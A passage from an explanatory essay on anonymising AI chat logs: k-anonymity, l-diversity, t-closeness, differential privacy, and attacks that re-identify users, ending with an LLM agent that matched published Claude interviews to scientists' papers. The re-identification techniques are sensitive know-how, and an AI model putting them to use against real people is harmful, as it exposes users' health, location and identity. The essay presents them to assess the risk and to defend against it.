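The rule would have protected Arnold much better than AOL did. Removing queries that appeared only once cuts her 224 queries to 84 and eliminates the searches for her relatives and her home town. The best remaining clue is a search for the humane society in Gwinnett County, which had 588,000 residents. Also removing queries that appeared twice eliminates that search.

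Small logs lose a larger share of their queries, because fewer people are available to repeat each one. When Erola Cañellas tried a related method on 1,000 users, it removed 88% of the queries at its most lenient setting and left 46% of the users with no queries. The losses would be greater still for chat messages. Thousands of people may type "damp landlord letter" into a search engine, but no two of them will paste in the same email and describe the same flat. Adar's rule, applied to the exact text of chats, would release greetings, stock requests and prompts copied from the internet. Copied jailbreak prompts are useful to safety researchers, but they are a small part of what researchers want to see.

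The rule becomes more practical if the company counts users per topic instead of per text, as Anthropic's Clio does with its clusters of conversations. But the company still needs a measure of distance between conversations to decide which ones count as the same topic.

### What to release for a group of chats

Language models have made measuring distance the easier of the two problems. A model can convert a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred or more long, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Freddie Mercury" and "Queen singer" are therefore close together without anyone looking them up in a catalogue. MDAV can run on embeddings just as it ran on session counts.

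A company can also average the three embeddings, but the result is a list of numbers that researchers can't read. If Aoife's letter about damp is grouped with a dispute over a deposit and a question about eviction, the average is probably near "trouble with a landlord". If her letter is grouped with a blood test and a train booking, the average may be closest to a subject that none of the three users raised. The company could have a model turn the average back into text, but the result would be an invented conversation.

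Grötzner and Tippe's *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026) rejects methods that protect prompts by adding random noise to word embeddings, because the noise changes the meaning in uncontrolled ways. Changing a variable name, for example, can stop code from running. Averaging moves each embedding towards its neighbours instead of in a random direction, so the meaning should change less when the embeddings in a group are close together, but it could change just as badly when they are far apart.

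The company could instead release the real conversation closest to the middle of the group. This keeps the text readable and true, but Erola Cañellas rejected the equivalent for search logs because it exposes whoever wrote the chosen log. If Aoife's letter is the most typical of three about damp, the release contains her conversation three times, once for each member. The release satisfies k-anonymity because every record is identical to two others, but her landlord can still find her conversation by searching for a sentence from his own email. This problem rarely arises with numbers, because a mean usually isn't any member's own figure.

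A third option is for a language model to read all the conversations in a group and summarize what they have in common, such as "tenants ask for help writing to landlords about repairs". This is the prose counterpart of Milani Fard and Wang's {fruit, beef}. However, their program can only output terms that cover something in every member's set, whereas a model might add that one tenant is a veterinary nurse, which would describe one person regardless of the group's size. The company would have to check that each statement is true of at least k users and delete the ones that aren't. Even a perfect summary would lose the sequence of turns, including that the assistant gave in when Aoife said the phone was her own.

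### Generalising until k people fit

The last option keeps each conversation separate and makes its details vaguer until they could describe at least k people. "A veterinary nurse in Ennis" might become "someone who works with animals in Ireland". This is generalisation rather than microaggregation, because the company doesn't group records. The company would need to know how many people fit each description, which it can't learn from the logs alone.

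*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents BRANCH, a system that uses a language model to estimate this number. The model orders the personal details in a text, works out which depend on which, and turns them into questions about population statistics. For a mother who works in technology in a certain town, it would multiply the town's population by the share of residents who work in technology, then by the share of those workers who are mothers. Dependence between details can change the estimate a lot. A model that reasoned without this structure put the rate of social anxiety at 10% for someone who had also said they were autistic, when the appropriate figure was 50%.

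Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and on 40 real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, 73% of its estimates of how many people fitted a text were within a factor of five of human annotators' figures, compared with 59% when the same model reasoned step by step without BRANCH. Results were about the same for the ChatGPT conversations as for the Reddit posts. In one case, step-by-step reasoning without BRANCH gave an estimate of 2.5 million people for a text that fitted only one. Repeating the estimate helps to catch errors. When GPT-4o ran BRANCH five times, 86% of the averaged estimates were within a factor of five if the runs agreed well, and 49% if they didn't.

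This accuracy is enough to tell a user that a post is risky, but not to enforce a threshold. If the estimate is five people and it is off by up to a factor of five, the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 25. About a quarter of estimates are off by more than that. The test was also easier than real use, because people had already marked the personal details in each text for the model.

Grötzner and Tippe enforced a threshold anyway, with a filter that rewrites a user's prompt before it reaches an AI company. Their goal, which they called semantic k-anonymity, is that at least five real people should fit the rewritten text. A language model first removes personal details that the request doesn't need. It then replaces names with invented ones, makes other details vaguer, and deletes whatever still seems to identify someone. The model guesses how many people fit the text, based on public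 records in its training data. The method deliberately leaves in confidential facts, such as an illness, if readers can't tell whom they describe.

Their test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 127 prompts and compared it with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names, numbers and other recognisable patterns. Gemini removed all the personal details that directly identify someone, and Presidio removed 53%. For trade secrets that can only be recognised from context, the figures were 90% and 3%. On 27 prompts written to be difficult, Gemini dealt with 82% of the personal data. The failures were all requests for career advice that included a dense biography. One described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication record, and two human experts couldn't agree whether the description fitted one person or more than five.

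Human judges found that the rewriting made a chatbot's answers much worse for 18% of prompts and somewhat worse for another 15%. In one case, the filter replaced the name of a photo editor with an invented one but kept the error code, which meant nothing for the invented product. If a shared log were rewritten this way, a researcher checking the assistant's advice would see an answer that was correct for the original question but didn't fit the rewritten one.

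An AI company would have some advantages over the users for whom Grötzner and Tippe designed the filter. The small models they tried on an ordinary computer couldn't do the task, but a company has large ones. At Grötzner and Tippe's cost of about 1.9 cents a prompt, filtering a million short prompts would cost $19,000. A company could also search its own records for other users who match a text, and make the text vaguer if there are too few. Zheng and colleagues, like Grötzner and Tippe, estimate how many people in the world fit a text, but k-anonymity depends on how many people in the release do. If 1,000 people fit Aoife's description but she is the only one of them in the log, a neighbour who knows that her chats are in it can still find her.

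### Messages, conversations or users

All of these methods protect whatever the company chooses to count as one record. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Query Log Publishing*, Xiong and Agichtein describe several choices for search logs: a user's whole history, a session, a single query, or only totals. Totals are enough to build a spelling corrector, most research on search needs sessions, and personalising results requires whole histories. Privacy gets worse as more queries are grouped under one label, because each query is another clue to the user's identity.

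The main units to group in chat logs are messages, conversations and users. Grouping single messages separates the assistant's answers from what came before them. Grouping conversations keeps each exchange together but cuts the link between one user's conversations. Grouping users preserves that link in principle, and is the only choice for which group size is the number of people.

The difference matters most for heavy users. Suppose a company groups conversations with k = 5, and a man in Ennis asks in five separate conversations how to read the messages on his ex-wife's phone. Any good distance measure will group these conversations together because they are nearly identical. The group satisfies the rule, and its summary reads "users in the west of Ireland ask how to read a former spouse's messages". The summary describes only one man, and his ex-wife may well recognise him.

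This isn't rare, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. Adar split the search histories of 5,546 AOL users into sessions wherever there was an hour's gap, then searched for the sessions most similar to each one. On average, 9% of the top results came from the same user, hundreds of times more than chance would produce. A company that groups by similarity is therefore likely to put one person's conversations together. Besides counting accounts instead of conversations, it should limit how many conversations each account can contribute, so that one person's 50 conversations don't outweigh single conversations from four other people.

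Counting users still doesn't protect the people they write about. Xiong and Agichtein note that the personal information in a query is often about someone other than the person typing. If five pupils at one school ask about the same teacher's divorce, grouping their conversations can make it hard to tell which pupil wrote what, but the teacher can still be identified.

A user's history can also be identifying even if each conversation in it is safe on its own. Adar gives the example of someone who searches for "Springfield" and, separately, for "Louisiana". Each search is harmless alone, because at least 51 American towns are called Springfield and millions of people live in Louisiana. But the Springfield in Louisiana had only 395 residents, so the two searches become identifying if the release shows that they came from the same user.

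Adar's remedy split each user into several apparent users, one for each interest. This made the pieces harder to link, and only 2% of the top matches now came from the same person. But it also divided Thelma Arnold into 165 apparent users, and researchers could no longer study how one interest related to another. A safety researcher could not use logs split this way to learn whether people who ask about self-harm also ask about medication doses.

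### Why long histories have few close neighbours

Grouping whole users would solve several of these problems if similar users existed, but they become rarer as histories get longer and more varied. Suppose a log records which topics from a fixed list each of a million users has ever raised, and each user has a 50% chance of having raised any given topic, independently of the other topics. The table shows how much these users would differ.

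| Topics recorded | Possible combinations | Topics on which two random users differ | Topics on which a user differs from the nearest other user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 50 | About 26 |
| 1,000 | About 10³⁰¹ | 500 | About 425 |

With a million users and 10 topics, almost 1,000 users share each combination, and a company could form groups of 100 without changing any data. With 1,000 topics, a user's nearest neighbour is barely more similar to them than a randomly chosen user. MDAV would still produce groups of the right size, but one grouping would be little better than another.

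Real interests are less random than this. People who ask about nappies also ask about sleep, so real neighbours are somewhat closer. But real logs are also sparse. Milani Fard and Wang's average user had searched for about 0.1% of the terms in their tree, and two people who each use so few terms may have hardly any in common. Future of Privacy Forum concludes that k-anonymity would require such broad categories, or so many deletions, that search data would lose much of its value for analysis. Chats add paragraphs of detail to every entry, and the order of events adds more.

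In one week, Aoife wrote to her landlord about damp and asked about prolactin, a locked phone and a train to Dublin. Many users did one of the first two, but perhaps nobody else did all four. If the company groups her with the four users nearest to her overall, the five won't be very similar, and a log that mixes their queries will attribute to her interests she never had. If it releases only what all five have in common, the log might be reduced to "asks about housing and health", which is true of millions of people and of almost no use to a safety researcher. The company can find closer matches by comparing users on ten broad topics instead of everything they wrote, but it then has to remove the rest of the text, which could still single her out.

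## When does a group of k users still reveal what each of them did?

A group of k users still reveals anything that all its members have in common, even though it hides which record belongs to whom. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, illustrates this with an invented hospital that publishes the records of 12 patients in groups of four, with shortened postal codes and age ranges. Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob and wants to know what is wrong with him. She knows that he is 31 and where he lives, so his record must be one of the four for people in their thirties in that area. All four patients have cancer, so Alice learns that Bob has cancer without knowing which record is his.

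In a homogeneity attack, someone learns a person's confidential attribute because everyone in that person's group shares it. The nine-user table, which MDAV divided into the groups ABC, DEF and GHI, allows this attack. Suppose H's flatmate knows that H uses the assistant three or four times a day, mostly after midnight. Only one group fits, with 23 sessions a week and 74% of messages after midnight. The flatmate can't tell which of its three rows is H's, but all three list self-harm as the main topic. A rough idea of H's habits is enough to identify the group, because the next closest has only 15 sessions a week and 22% of messages after midnight.

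Replacing each topic with the most common one in its group would not protect H, because all three members of GHI already have the same topic.

### Why good groups tend to be uniform

Some groups are uniform by chance, meaning that all their members share the same confidential value. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine a file of 60,000 people in groups of five, with a confidential attribute that has three equally common values and is unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. The first member of a group can have any value, and each of the other four has a one in three chance of matching it, so 1 group in 81 is uniform. This exposes about 740 people, in about 148 of the 12,000 groups.

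This is the favourable case because it requires the two kinds of attribute to be unrelated, which is unlikely in a usage log. How people use an assistant depends partly on what they use it for. Pupils with homework questions will mostly write on school days, and office workers during office hours. Two users who behave alike are therefore more likely than two random users to share a topic. The better microaggregation groups users who behave alike, the more often the members of a group will also share a topic.

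Soria-Comas and colleagues wanted to build groups with varied confidential values. They considered starting with similar records and adding more until the group was varied enough, but rejected the idea because a group may have to grow to nearly the whole file when the quasi-identifiers strongly predict the confidential attribute.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict a fact about a person from the people most similar to them, rely on the same relationship. If such a program could predict users' topics from their behaviour, then groups of users with similar behaviour will have nearly uniform topics. Safety researchers may want to learn exactly this kind of relationship. For example, the finding that heavy night-time users mostly talk about self-harm would be useful to them, but it would also expose H.

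### Why a larger k does not solve the problem

Suppose a share p of the users in one region of the data talk mainly about self-harm. The region might be people with more than 20 sessions a week who mostly write after midnight. If a company forms a group of k users from that region, the chance that all k talk mainly about self-harm is p^k.

| Group size | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
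| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 0.5% | 61% |

At p = 90%, raising k from 5 to 50 almost eliminates uniform groups, but it doesn't reduce the flatmate's average confidence. On average, 90% of a group's members talk about self-harm whatever the group's size, so a flatmate who can place H in the group will be about 90% confident that H does too. In groups of 5, that confidence varies, reaching certainty in some groups and falling below 90% in others. When k = 50, nearly every group has between 41 and 49 users who talk about self-harm, so everybody in the region is exposed to roughly the same degree.

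The remaining 10% are harmed too. In a typical group of 50, five users have a different main topic from the rest, and anyone who works out that they are in the group will probably assume they share the majority's topic. Machanavajjhala and colleagues count such people as victims, because nobody wants others to be nearly certain that they have AIDS, whether or not it is true.

Xiao, Yi and Tao (2009) explain in *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* that no value of k removes the problem, because k-anonymity sets no condition on the confidential values in a group. A larger k helps only when it forces a group to include people from outside its region who behave differently. Among the nine users, this happened at k = 4, when E joined G, H and I. The flatmate's confidence about H would fall from 100% to 75%, but only because the grouping got much worse.

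Machanavajjhala and colleagues grouped records in real files by generalisation and measured how often the groups were uniform. One file held census records of 45,222 Americans, with five quasi-identifiers and a confidential attribute, salary, divided into two classes. At k = 2, an average of 13,575 people were in groups where at least 95% of members had the same salary class. At k = 50, the average was 8,002, or 18% of the file. Some of these groups were nearly uniform because one class is more common than the other.

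The attack affected a much smaller share of their other file, which held 4.6 million sales records from the retailer Lands' End. The confidential attribute was cost, in 147 bands, and on average at most about 4,200 records, less than 0.1% of the file, were in nearly uniform groups. A group is much less likely to be uniform when the attribute has many possible values than when it has two. Machanavajjhala and colleagues write that the attack affects a very large fraction of both datasets, but their figures support this only for the census.

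### When the text itself forms the groups

So far, the groups have been based on behaviour, with topic in a separate column. Machanavajjhala and colleagues require this separation by allowing only non-sensitive attributes in their definition of a quasi-identifier. Soria-Comas and colleagues allow quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes to overlap. In chat text, as in search queries, they overlap almost completely.

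A company that groups conversations by meaning puts members in the same group because they share a topic. The share p is therefore close to 100% by design, and a better measure of meaning brings it even closer.

This exposes people only if a reader can tell who is in the group. H's flatmate can't connect H with a group described only as "users ask how to cope with urges to self-harm". But a description with identifying details, such as "student nurses in Galway ask how to hide self-harm from colleagues", casts suspicion on every student nurse in Galway who is known to use the assistant. For those who are in the group, being recognised as members reveals what they asked.

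Grouping whole users by their text can also reveal what each of them did, because a reader who knows one thing a user wrote can find the group and learn what else its members have in common. Suppose the company groups Aoife with four other tenants in the west of Ireland who wrote to a landlord about damp and also asked about raised prolactin, then releases what the five have in common. Aoife's landlord knows about the damp, so he looks for the group that mentions it and learns about the blood test. Someone at the laboratory could start from the blood test and learn about the damp. The company can't decide in advance which of the two facts is the quasi-identifier, because that depends on who is reading. If the five had been less alike, they might have had only "housing and health" in common, and the landlord would have learned almost nothing.

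### Requiring variety in every group

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the confidential attribute. The loosest version requires only l different values. Xiao and colleagues use a stricter and widely adopted version, in which no value may make up more than 1/l of a group. With l = 2, someone who finds a person's group can be at most 50% confident that the person has any particular value. This limit assumes that whoever finds the group has no reason to think one member more likely than another to have that value. *Anonymization with Worst-Case Distribution-Based Background Knowledge* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2009) shows how a 2-diverse group fails without that assumption.

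Two other versions measure how evenly the values are spread. Entropy l-diversity requires

−Σ pₛ log pₛ ≥ log l

where pₛ is the share of the group with value s. The left-hand side is largest when all values are equally common. Recursive (c, l)-diversity instead requires

r₁ < c(rₗ + rₗ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

where m is the number of values in the group, r₁ is how many members have the most common one, r₂ how many have the next most common, and so on. The company chooses c, and a larger c lets the most common value dominate more.

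A release can satisfy l-diversity without losing much useful detail. In the hospital example, the repaired release shows one more digit of some postal codes and uses a single age range for patients aged 40 or under. The groups still have four members, but each now contains all three conditions in the file. Two of the four patients in Bob's group have cancer, so Alice would put his chance of having it at 50%. The rate in the whole file is 42% (5 of 12 patients), so she learns little more from knowing his group. On a 5% sample of the census data, with occupation as the confidential attribute, Machanavajjhala and colleagues found that the best l-diverse versions were often about as useful as the best k-anonymous versions with k = l.

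However, Xiao and colleagues proved that making a dataset l-diverse while deleting as few quasi-identifier values as possible is NP-hard when the confidential attribute has three or more values. A company would have to rely on heuristics, as it does for microaggregation.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues mention a simpler way to enforce the rule, which is to delete every group that breaks it. For the nine users, this would mean deleting GHI, which contains every user whose main topic is self-harm. The release would pass the test, but a researcher would conclude that nobody in the log talks mainly about self-harm.

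### Varied groups that still give people away

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, describe two attacks that work even on l-diverse groups. One, the skewness attack, works when a sensitive value is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus, and one group has equal numbers of positive and negative members. The group satisfies every version of 2-diversity, yet anyone who knows that a person is in it will raise their estimate of the chance that the person is positive from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positive members and one negative has the same entropy as a group with one positive member and 49 negative, although knowing that someone is in the first group allows a far more damaging inference about them.

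Safety flags are likely to be rare in the same way. If 100 of 10,000 users have a flag and every group must contain both flagged and unflagged users, the company can form at most 100 groups. The groups would then average at least 100 members, even if k were 5. Li and colleagues note that most of this mixing is unnecessary, because few people mind others knowing that they tested negative. Machanavajjhala and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by letting the data owner exempt harmless values. A company could then leave groups of unflagged users as they are, but it would still have to avoid concentrating flagged users in a few groups.

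The similarity attack exploits values that differ in name but mean nearly the same thing. In an example from Li and colleagues, a group of three patients has gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer. The group is 3-diverse, but a reader still learns that each patient has a stomach disease. Similarly, salaries of $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 are all different, but all low. Li and colleagues tested for this problem by sorting the 14 occupations in a census file into three broad classes. They generated the 21 versions of the file that met entropy 2-diversity with no more generalisation than necessary. In 13 of them, at least one group had occupations from only one class. In one version, such groups revealed the occupation class of 916 of the 30,162 people.

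Chat text is especially vulnerable to this attack, because people rarely use the same words twice. G might write about urges to self-harm, H about hiding scars from a sister, and I about what to tell a doctor. A program that counts different texts would pass the group as 3-diverse, even though all three chats are about self-harm. It would pass nearly every group of k chats as k-diverse in the same way. The company therefore has to sort the chats into topics before it can check for variety. If the topics are too narrow, GHI still passes. If they are so broad that self-harm and insomnia both count as "health", the company will break up groups that would have exposed nobody.

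### Making each group resemble the whole file

Li and colleagues' own remedy is t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the confidential attribute in every group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole file. They reason that anyone who releases data intends people to learn the overall figures, such as the share of users who talk about self-harm. The company should therefore limit only what a reader learns beyond those figures by finding a particular person's group.

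The usual distance is the earth mover's distance. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes, and measures the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. If all topics count as equally different from each other, the distance is

D = ½ Σ |pₛ − qₛ|

where pₛ is the share of the group with topic s and qₛ is the share of the whole file. In GHI, self-harm has a share of 100%, compared with 33% overall, and the other topics together have 0%, compared with 67%. The distance is ½(0.67 + 0.67) = 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1.

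The distance can also account for meaning, which helps against the similarity attack. Li and colleagues arrange diseases in a tree, so that two stomach diseases are closer to each other than a stomach disease is to a lung disease. The group with three stomach diseases is then 0.5 from the overall distribution, while a group with an ulcer, stomach cancer and pneumonia is only 0.278 from it. An AI company would need a similar tree of topics, with all the ways of talking about self-harm on the same branch.

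A single value of t suits common attributes better than rare ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 40% to 50% both count as a distance of 0.1, although the first reveals much more. They found that t = 0.2 hardly reduced the quality of their data. But if 1% of all users had a safety flag, t = 0.2 would allow a group in which 21% did. Their two measures of quality also depended only on group size, so they would not have detected a loss of quality from grouping less similar users together if group sizes stayed the same.

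### What the repairs cost the nine users

The table shows the cheapest grouping of the nine users under four different rules, with at least three users in every group.

| Rule | Groups | Highest share of self-harm in any group | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size only | ABC, DEF, GHI | 100% | 0.6% |
| At least two topics in each group | ABCDF, EGHI | 75% | 29% |
| No topic above half of a group | ABC, DEFGHI | 50% | 52% |
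| Self-harm at its overall share in every group | ACG, BDH, EFI | 33% | 95% |

Under the last rule, the flatmate learns nothing about H beyond the overall figure, whichever group they pick, because one in three users in every group talks about self-harm. But the groups' averages are 10 sessions with 27% after midnight, 14 with 34%, and 18 with 41%, which describe almost none of the nine users. Forming three groups of three at random would lose 75% of the information on average. This grouping loses 95% because the company has to separate the three most similar users and put each with people who behave very differently.

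A researcher would also wrongly conclude that users who talk about self-harm have the same number of sessions and the same share of late-night messages as the average user. These users really average 23 sessions a week and send 74% of their messages after midnight, but in the regrouped release they appear to have 14 sessions and to send 34% after midnight. Li and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that t-closeness limits what a release shows about the relationship between quasi-identifiers and confidential attributes, and that this needs limiting because a clear picture of the relationship allows attribute disclosure.

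### Whether real logs would be easier to protect

A defender of microaggregation could reply that nine users in three tight clusters are an unfair test, because behaviour in this example perfectly predicts which users talk about self-harm. A real log has millions of users, and most kinds of behaviour are less closely tied to topic. If many people with other interests also had about 24 sessions a week, mostly at night, the company could mix them with H without distorting the data much.

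The best evidence for this reply comes from Soria-Comas and colleagues, who built t-closeness into microaggregation in three ways. The simplest method runs MDAV and then repeatedly merges the group that differs most from the whole file with its nearest neighbour. It often produces very large groups. With t = 0.01, it merged all 1,080 records in a census file into one group.

Their most successful method starts with the confidential attribute. It sorts the records by that attribute, cuts the sorted list into k equal layers, and builds each group by taking one record from every layer, choosing records with similar quasi-identifiers. The grouping ACG, BDH, EFI follows the same principle, with one user from a self-harm layer, one from a coding layer and one from a layer of other topics. For n records, this method needs groups of about

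n / (2(n − 1)t + 1)

records, rounded up, or k if that is larger. In a large file this is close to 1/(2t), so t = 0.01 requires groups of about 50 whether the log has ten thousand users or ten million.

The method lost less information than the other two on all three files that Soria-Comas and colleagues tried. Its advantage was smallest on census data where the correlation between quasi-identifiers and the confidential attribute was 0.92. The advantage was larger on census data with a correlation of 0.52, which they consider the most usual situation, and on 23,435 hospital stays with a correlation of 0.129. This supports the defenders' view that mixing loses less information when relationships are weak. But none of the three files was a usage log, and all the confidential attributes were amounts of money, which have a natural order that topics lack.

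More users alone do not help. A larger log lets the company find closer neighbours for H, but if 90% of the people who behave like H talk about self-harm, 90% of the closer neighbours will too. To lower the overall share in their groups to one third, the company would have to add about 17 users from elsewhere who do not talk about self-harm for every 10 from H's region. The defenders are therefore right about logs in which users with different topics behave alike and the company compares them on only a few attributes, but wrong about groups based on text, where p is close to 100% however many users there are.

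Even when mixing has few other drawbacks, it limits what researchers can learn about rare events. Suppose 1% of a million users have a safety flag and the company uses the layered method with t = 0.01. Half of the groups of 50 would contain one flagged user, and the other half would contain none. The flag rate for any kind of user would then appear to be at most 2%, even if the true rate for some kinds were 30%.

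### Adding noise to the counts

Another possible defence is to release only the number of users in each group with each topic, with random noise added to those numbers. This can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. Liu and Zhao (2021), in *Disclosure Risk from Homogeneity Attack in Differentially Private Frequency Distribution*, calculated how often a group whose members all share the same topic still appears uniform after noise is added.

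Take a group of n users who all have the same topic, out of K possible topics. The true counts are n for that topic and zero for the others. The group still looks uniform if the noise leaves all K − 1 zeros below one half, so that they round to zero, and doesn't wipe out the n. For the most common type of noise, the probability is

(1 − ½e^(−ε/2))^(K−1) × (1 − ½e^((½−n)ε))

The table applies this formula to a group of ten.

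| ε | Still uniform, 2 possible topics | Still uniform, 5 possible topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 6% |
| 1 | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 96% | 85% |

These figures overstate how much the noise protects users. If it changes the counts from ten and zero to ten and one, the group no longer counts as uniform, but the flatmate can still be about 90% confident. Noise can also make a mixed group look uniform. In a group where nine users talk about self-harm and one doesn't, noise at ε = 1 hides the exception about 30% of the time. Liu and Zhao count such cases as a disclosure risk because the release gives the right topic for most of the group.

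Differential privacy isn't guaranteed to prevent this inference, because it limits only what H's own data adds. If H's record were missing, the counts for the other nine users would still suggest self-harm. To hide the shared topic of a group of ten, the noise has to be about as large as the group, which takes an ε of around 0.1. A researcher can't learn much from that group either, but can add up the counts from hundreds of similar groups. Most of the noise then cancels out, provided the company hasn't replaced negative counts with zero. The researcher may find that 90% of heavy night-time users talk about self-harm. The flatmate could apply that finding to H, and differential privacy doesn't rule this out, because the finding would be almost the same without H's data.

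## What can an attacker do who already knows something about a user?

Varied confidential values in a group protect its members only against people who can't rule any of those values out, and neighbours, colleagues and relatives often can. In a background-knowledge attack, someone uses facts from outside the release to rule out members or values of a group until only one or a few possibilities remain.

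Martin, Kifer and colleagues (2007), in *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing*, describe a hospital that publishes ten patients' records in two groups of five, one of men and one of women. The men have two cases of flu, two of lung cancer and one of mumps. Alice can tell that her neighbour Ed is in this group, so she puts the chance that he has lung cancer at 2/5. Then she remembers that Ed had mumps as a child and is very unlikely to get it again. That leaves four possible rows, two of them lung cancer, so the chance rises to 1/2. If she also learns that he doesn't have flu, only lung cancer is left.

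The same attack defeats the repairs to the nine-user table. Requiring two topics in every group lowered the flatmate's confidence that H talks mainly about self-harm to 75%, but the only other topic in H's group is legal questions, so a flatmate who knows that H has no legal troubles is certain again. Under the stricter rule, which allowed no topic above half of a group, H's group of six has three users on self-harm, two on coding and one on legal questions. Knowing that H doesn't write code raises the flatmate's confidence from 50% to 75%, and also ruling out legal questions raises it to 100%. The stricter rule destroys a lot of information but only makes the flatmate need one more fact, which most flatmates would have.

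### One fact about somebody else

The outside fact can be about someone other than the target. Alice also lives across the street from a married couple, Charlie and Hannah, who both went to the hospital. Charlie is in the men's group and Hannah is in the women's group, where two of the five patients have flu. Alice therefore starts with a 2/5 chance that Charlie has flu. But she knows that Hannah recently had a flu shot and Charlie didn't, so if Hannah caught flu, Charlie almost certainly did too.

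Charlie could be any of five rows and Hannah any of five others, which makes 25 equally likely combinations:

| | Hannah has flu | Hannah does not |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie has flu | 4 | 6 |
| Charlie does not | 6 (ruled out) | 9 |

Alice's knowledge rules out the six combinations in which Hannah has flu and Charlie doesn't. Charlie has flu in 10 of the remaining 19, so her estimate of the chance that Charlie has flu rises from 40% to 53%. L-diversity guards against attackers who rule out values for one person. It doesn't cover this kind of reasoning, in which Alice learns nothing directly about Charlie's health.

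Facts like this add up. Suppose a teacher knows that a pupil, Cian, copies whatever his friends do. If any of three friends uses the assistant mainly for homework, then so does Cian. The four are in four different groups, and in each group 40% of members mainly ask about homework. If p is the share in Cian's group, q the share in each friend's group and m the number of friends, the teacher's estimate for Cian is

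p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^m)

This is 53% with one such friend, 65% with two and 76% with three.

Martin and colleagues use statements of this form, which they call "basic implications", as their unit of knowledge. In each one, if certain people have certain values, then at least one of certain other statements about people's values is true. Ruling out a value also counts as one unit. Because each person has only one recorded value, "if Ed has flu, then Ed has ovarian cancer" can be true only if Ed doesn't have flu. They prove that enough units can express anything an attacker might know about the confidential values, provided the attacker already knows who is in each group.

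A company can't know which facts an attacker has, so Martin and colleagues look for the most damaging ones. They call a release (c, k)-safe if no set of k facts could make an attacker's confidence about any person's value reach c. Here k is the number of facts, not the size of a group. Working out what one set of facts reveals can be intractable, but finding the worst set is fast because it always has the same form as the teacher's knowledge, with several separate conditions that all lead to the same conclusion about one person. The time grows with the number of groups and with the cube of the number of facts. Merging groups never makes the worst case worse, so a company can start with small groups and merge them until the release is (c, k)-safe.

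The paper says that 10/19 is the most that a single fact can reveal about the hospital's table, but its own formula gives a higher figure. If Alice learns only that Ed doesn't have flu, three rows remain and two of them are lung cancer, so the chance that Ed has lung cancer is 2/3. Ruling out a common value can therefore reveal more than an inference about a spouse. In the paper's experiment on 45,222 census records, with 14 occupations as the confidential values, implications revealed more than the same number of ruled-out values, but not much more.

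A company can't use the measure to decide how many facts to assume an attacker knows. Thirteen facts are always enough to identify a person's occupation from 14 possibilities, and an attacker who knows everyone's confidential value except Bob's can work out Bob's from any grouped release. The method also needs a confidential column with a fixed set of values, which chat text lacks.

### How much chats give away

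*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) ran a commercial detector of personal details on 5,000 English-language conversations sampled from WildChat, the public set of donated chats. The detector found personal details in over 70% of queries, even though WildChat's makers had already used Presidio to remove the ones it could find. This figure overstates the danger, because most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and people's names were most common in requests for stories and role-play, where many presumably belong to invented characters. However, nearly 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic that these detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Personal details also appeared in tasks that sound harmless, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests.

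In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues found private data in only 8% of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. They used a language model to judge each disclosure in context, which probably excluded many harmless names. The conversations were ones that users had shared through public links, and people are less likely to share a chat they find embarrassing, so the rate in a company's full logs could be higher. Of the conversations with private data, 49% contained something that identified the user, 40% a location and 3% health information. In longer conversations, 60% of disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, so a company that screened only the opening messages would miss most of them.

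A disclosure doesn't identify anyone until somebody connects it with a person. Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Story*, made such connections by hand. They noticed that some WildChat users were asking for news articles about particular places, so they searched the websites of two local news agencies for text like the chatbot's drafts. They could match the chats to 111 published articles because journalists had published the chatbot's replies with few changes, usually within a day. In one chat, a journalist had pasted in a whole WhatsApp conversation with a source who had never used the chatbot, including the source's phone number and details of the health of the source's children. WildChat's makers removed the conversations after Brigham and colleagues told them, but they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

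### Letting a language model do the searching

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which Claude asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. The interviews resemble usage logs because each one is a typed exchange between a person and Claude.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists in the 125 interviews. A language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and a second model with web search looked for publications that matched the research described. Li checked the strongest candidates by hand and concluded that six of the 24 interviews matched specific works. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. The other matches narrowed the possibilities to a list of co-authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about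 four minutes.

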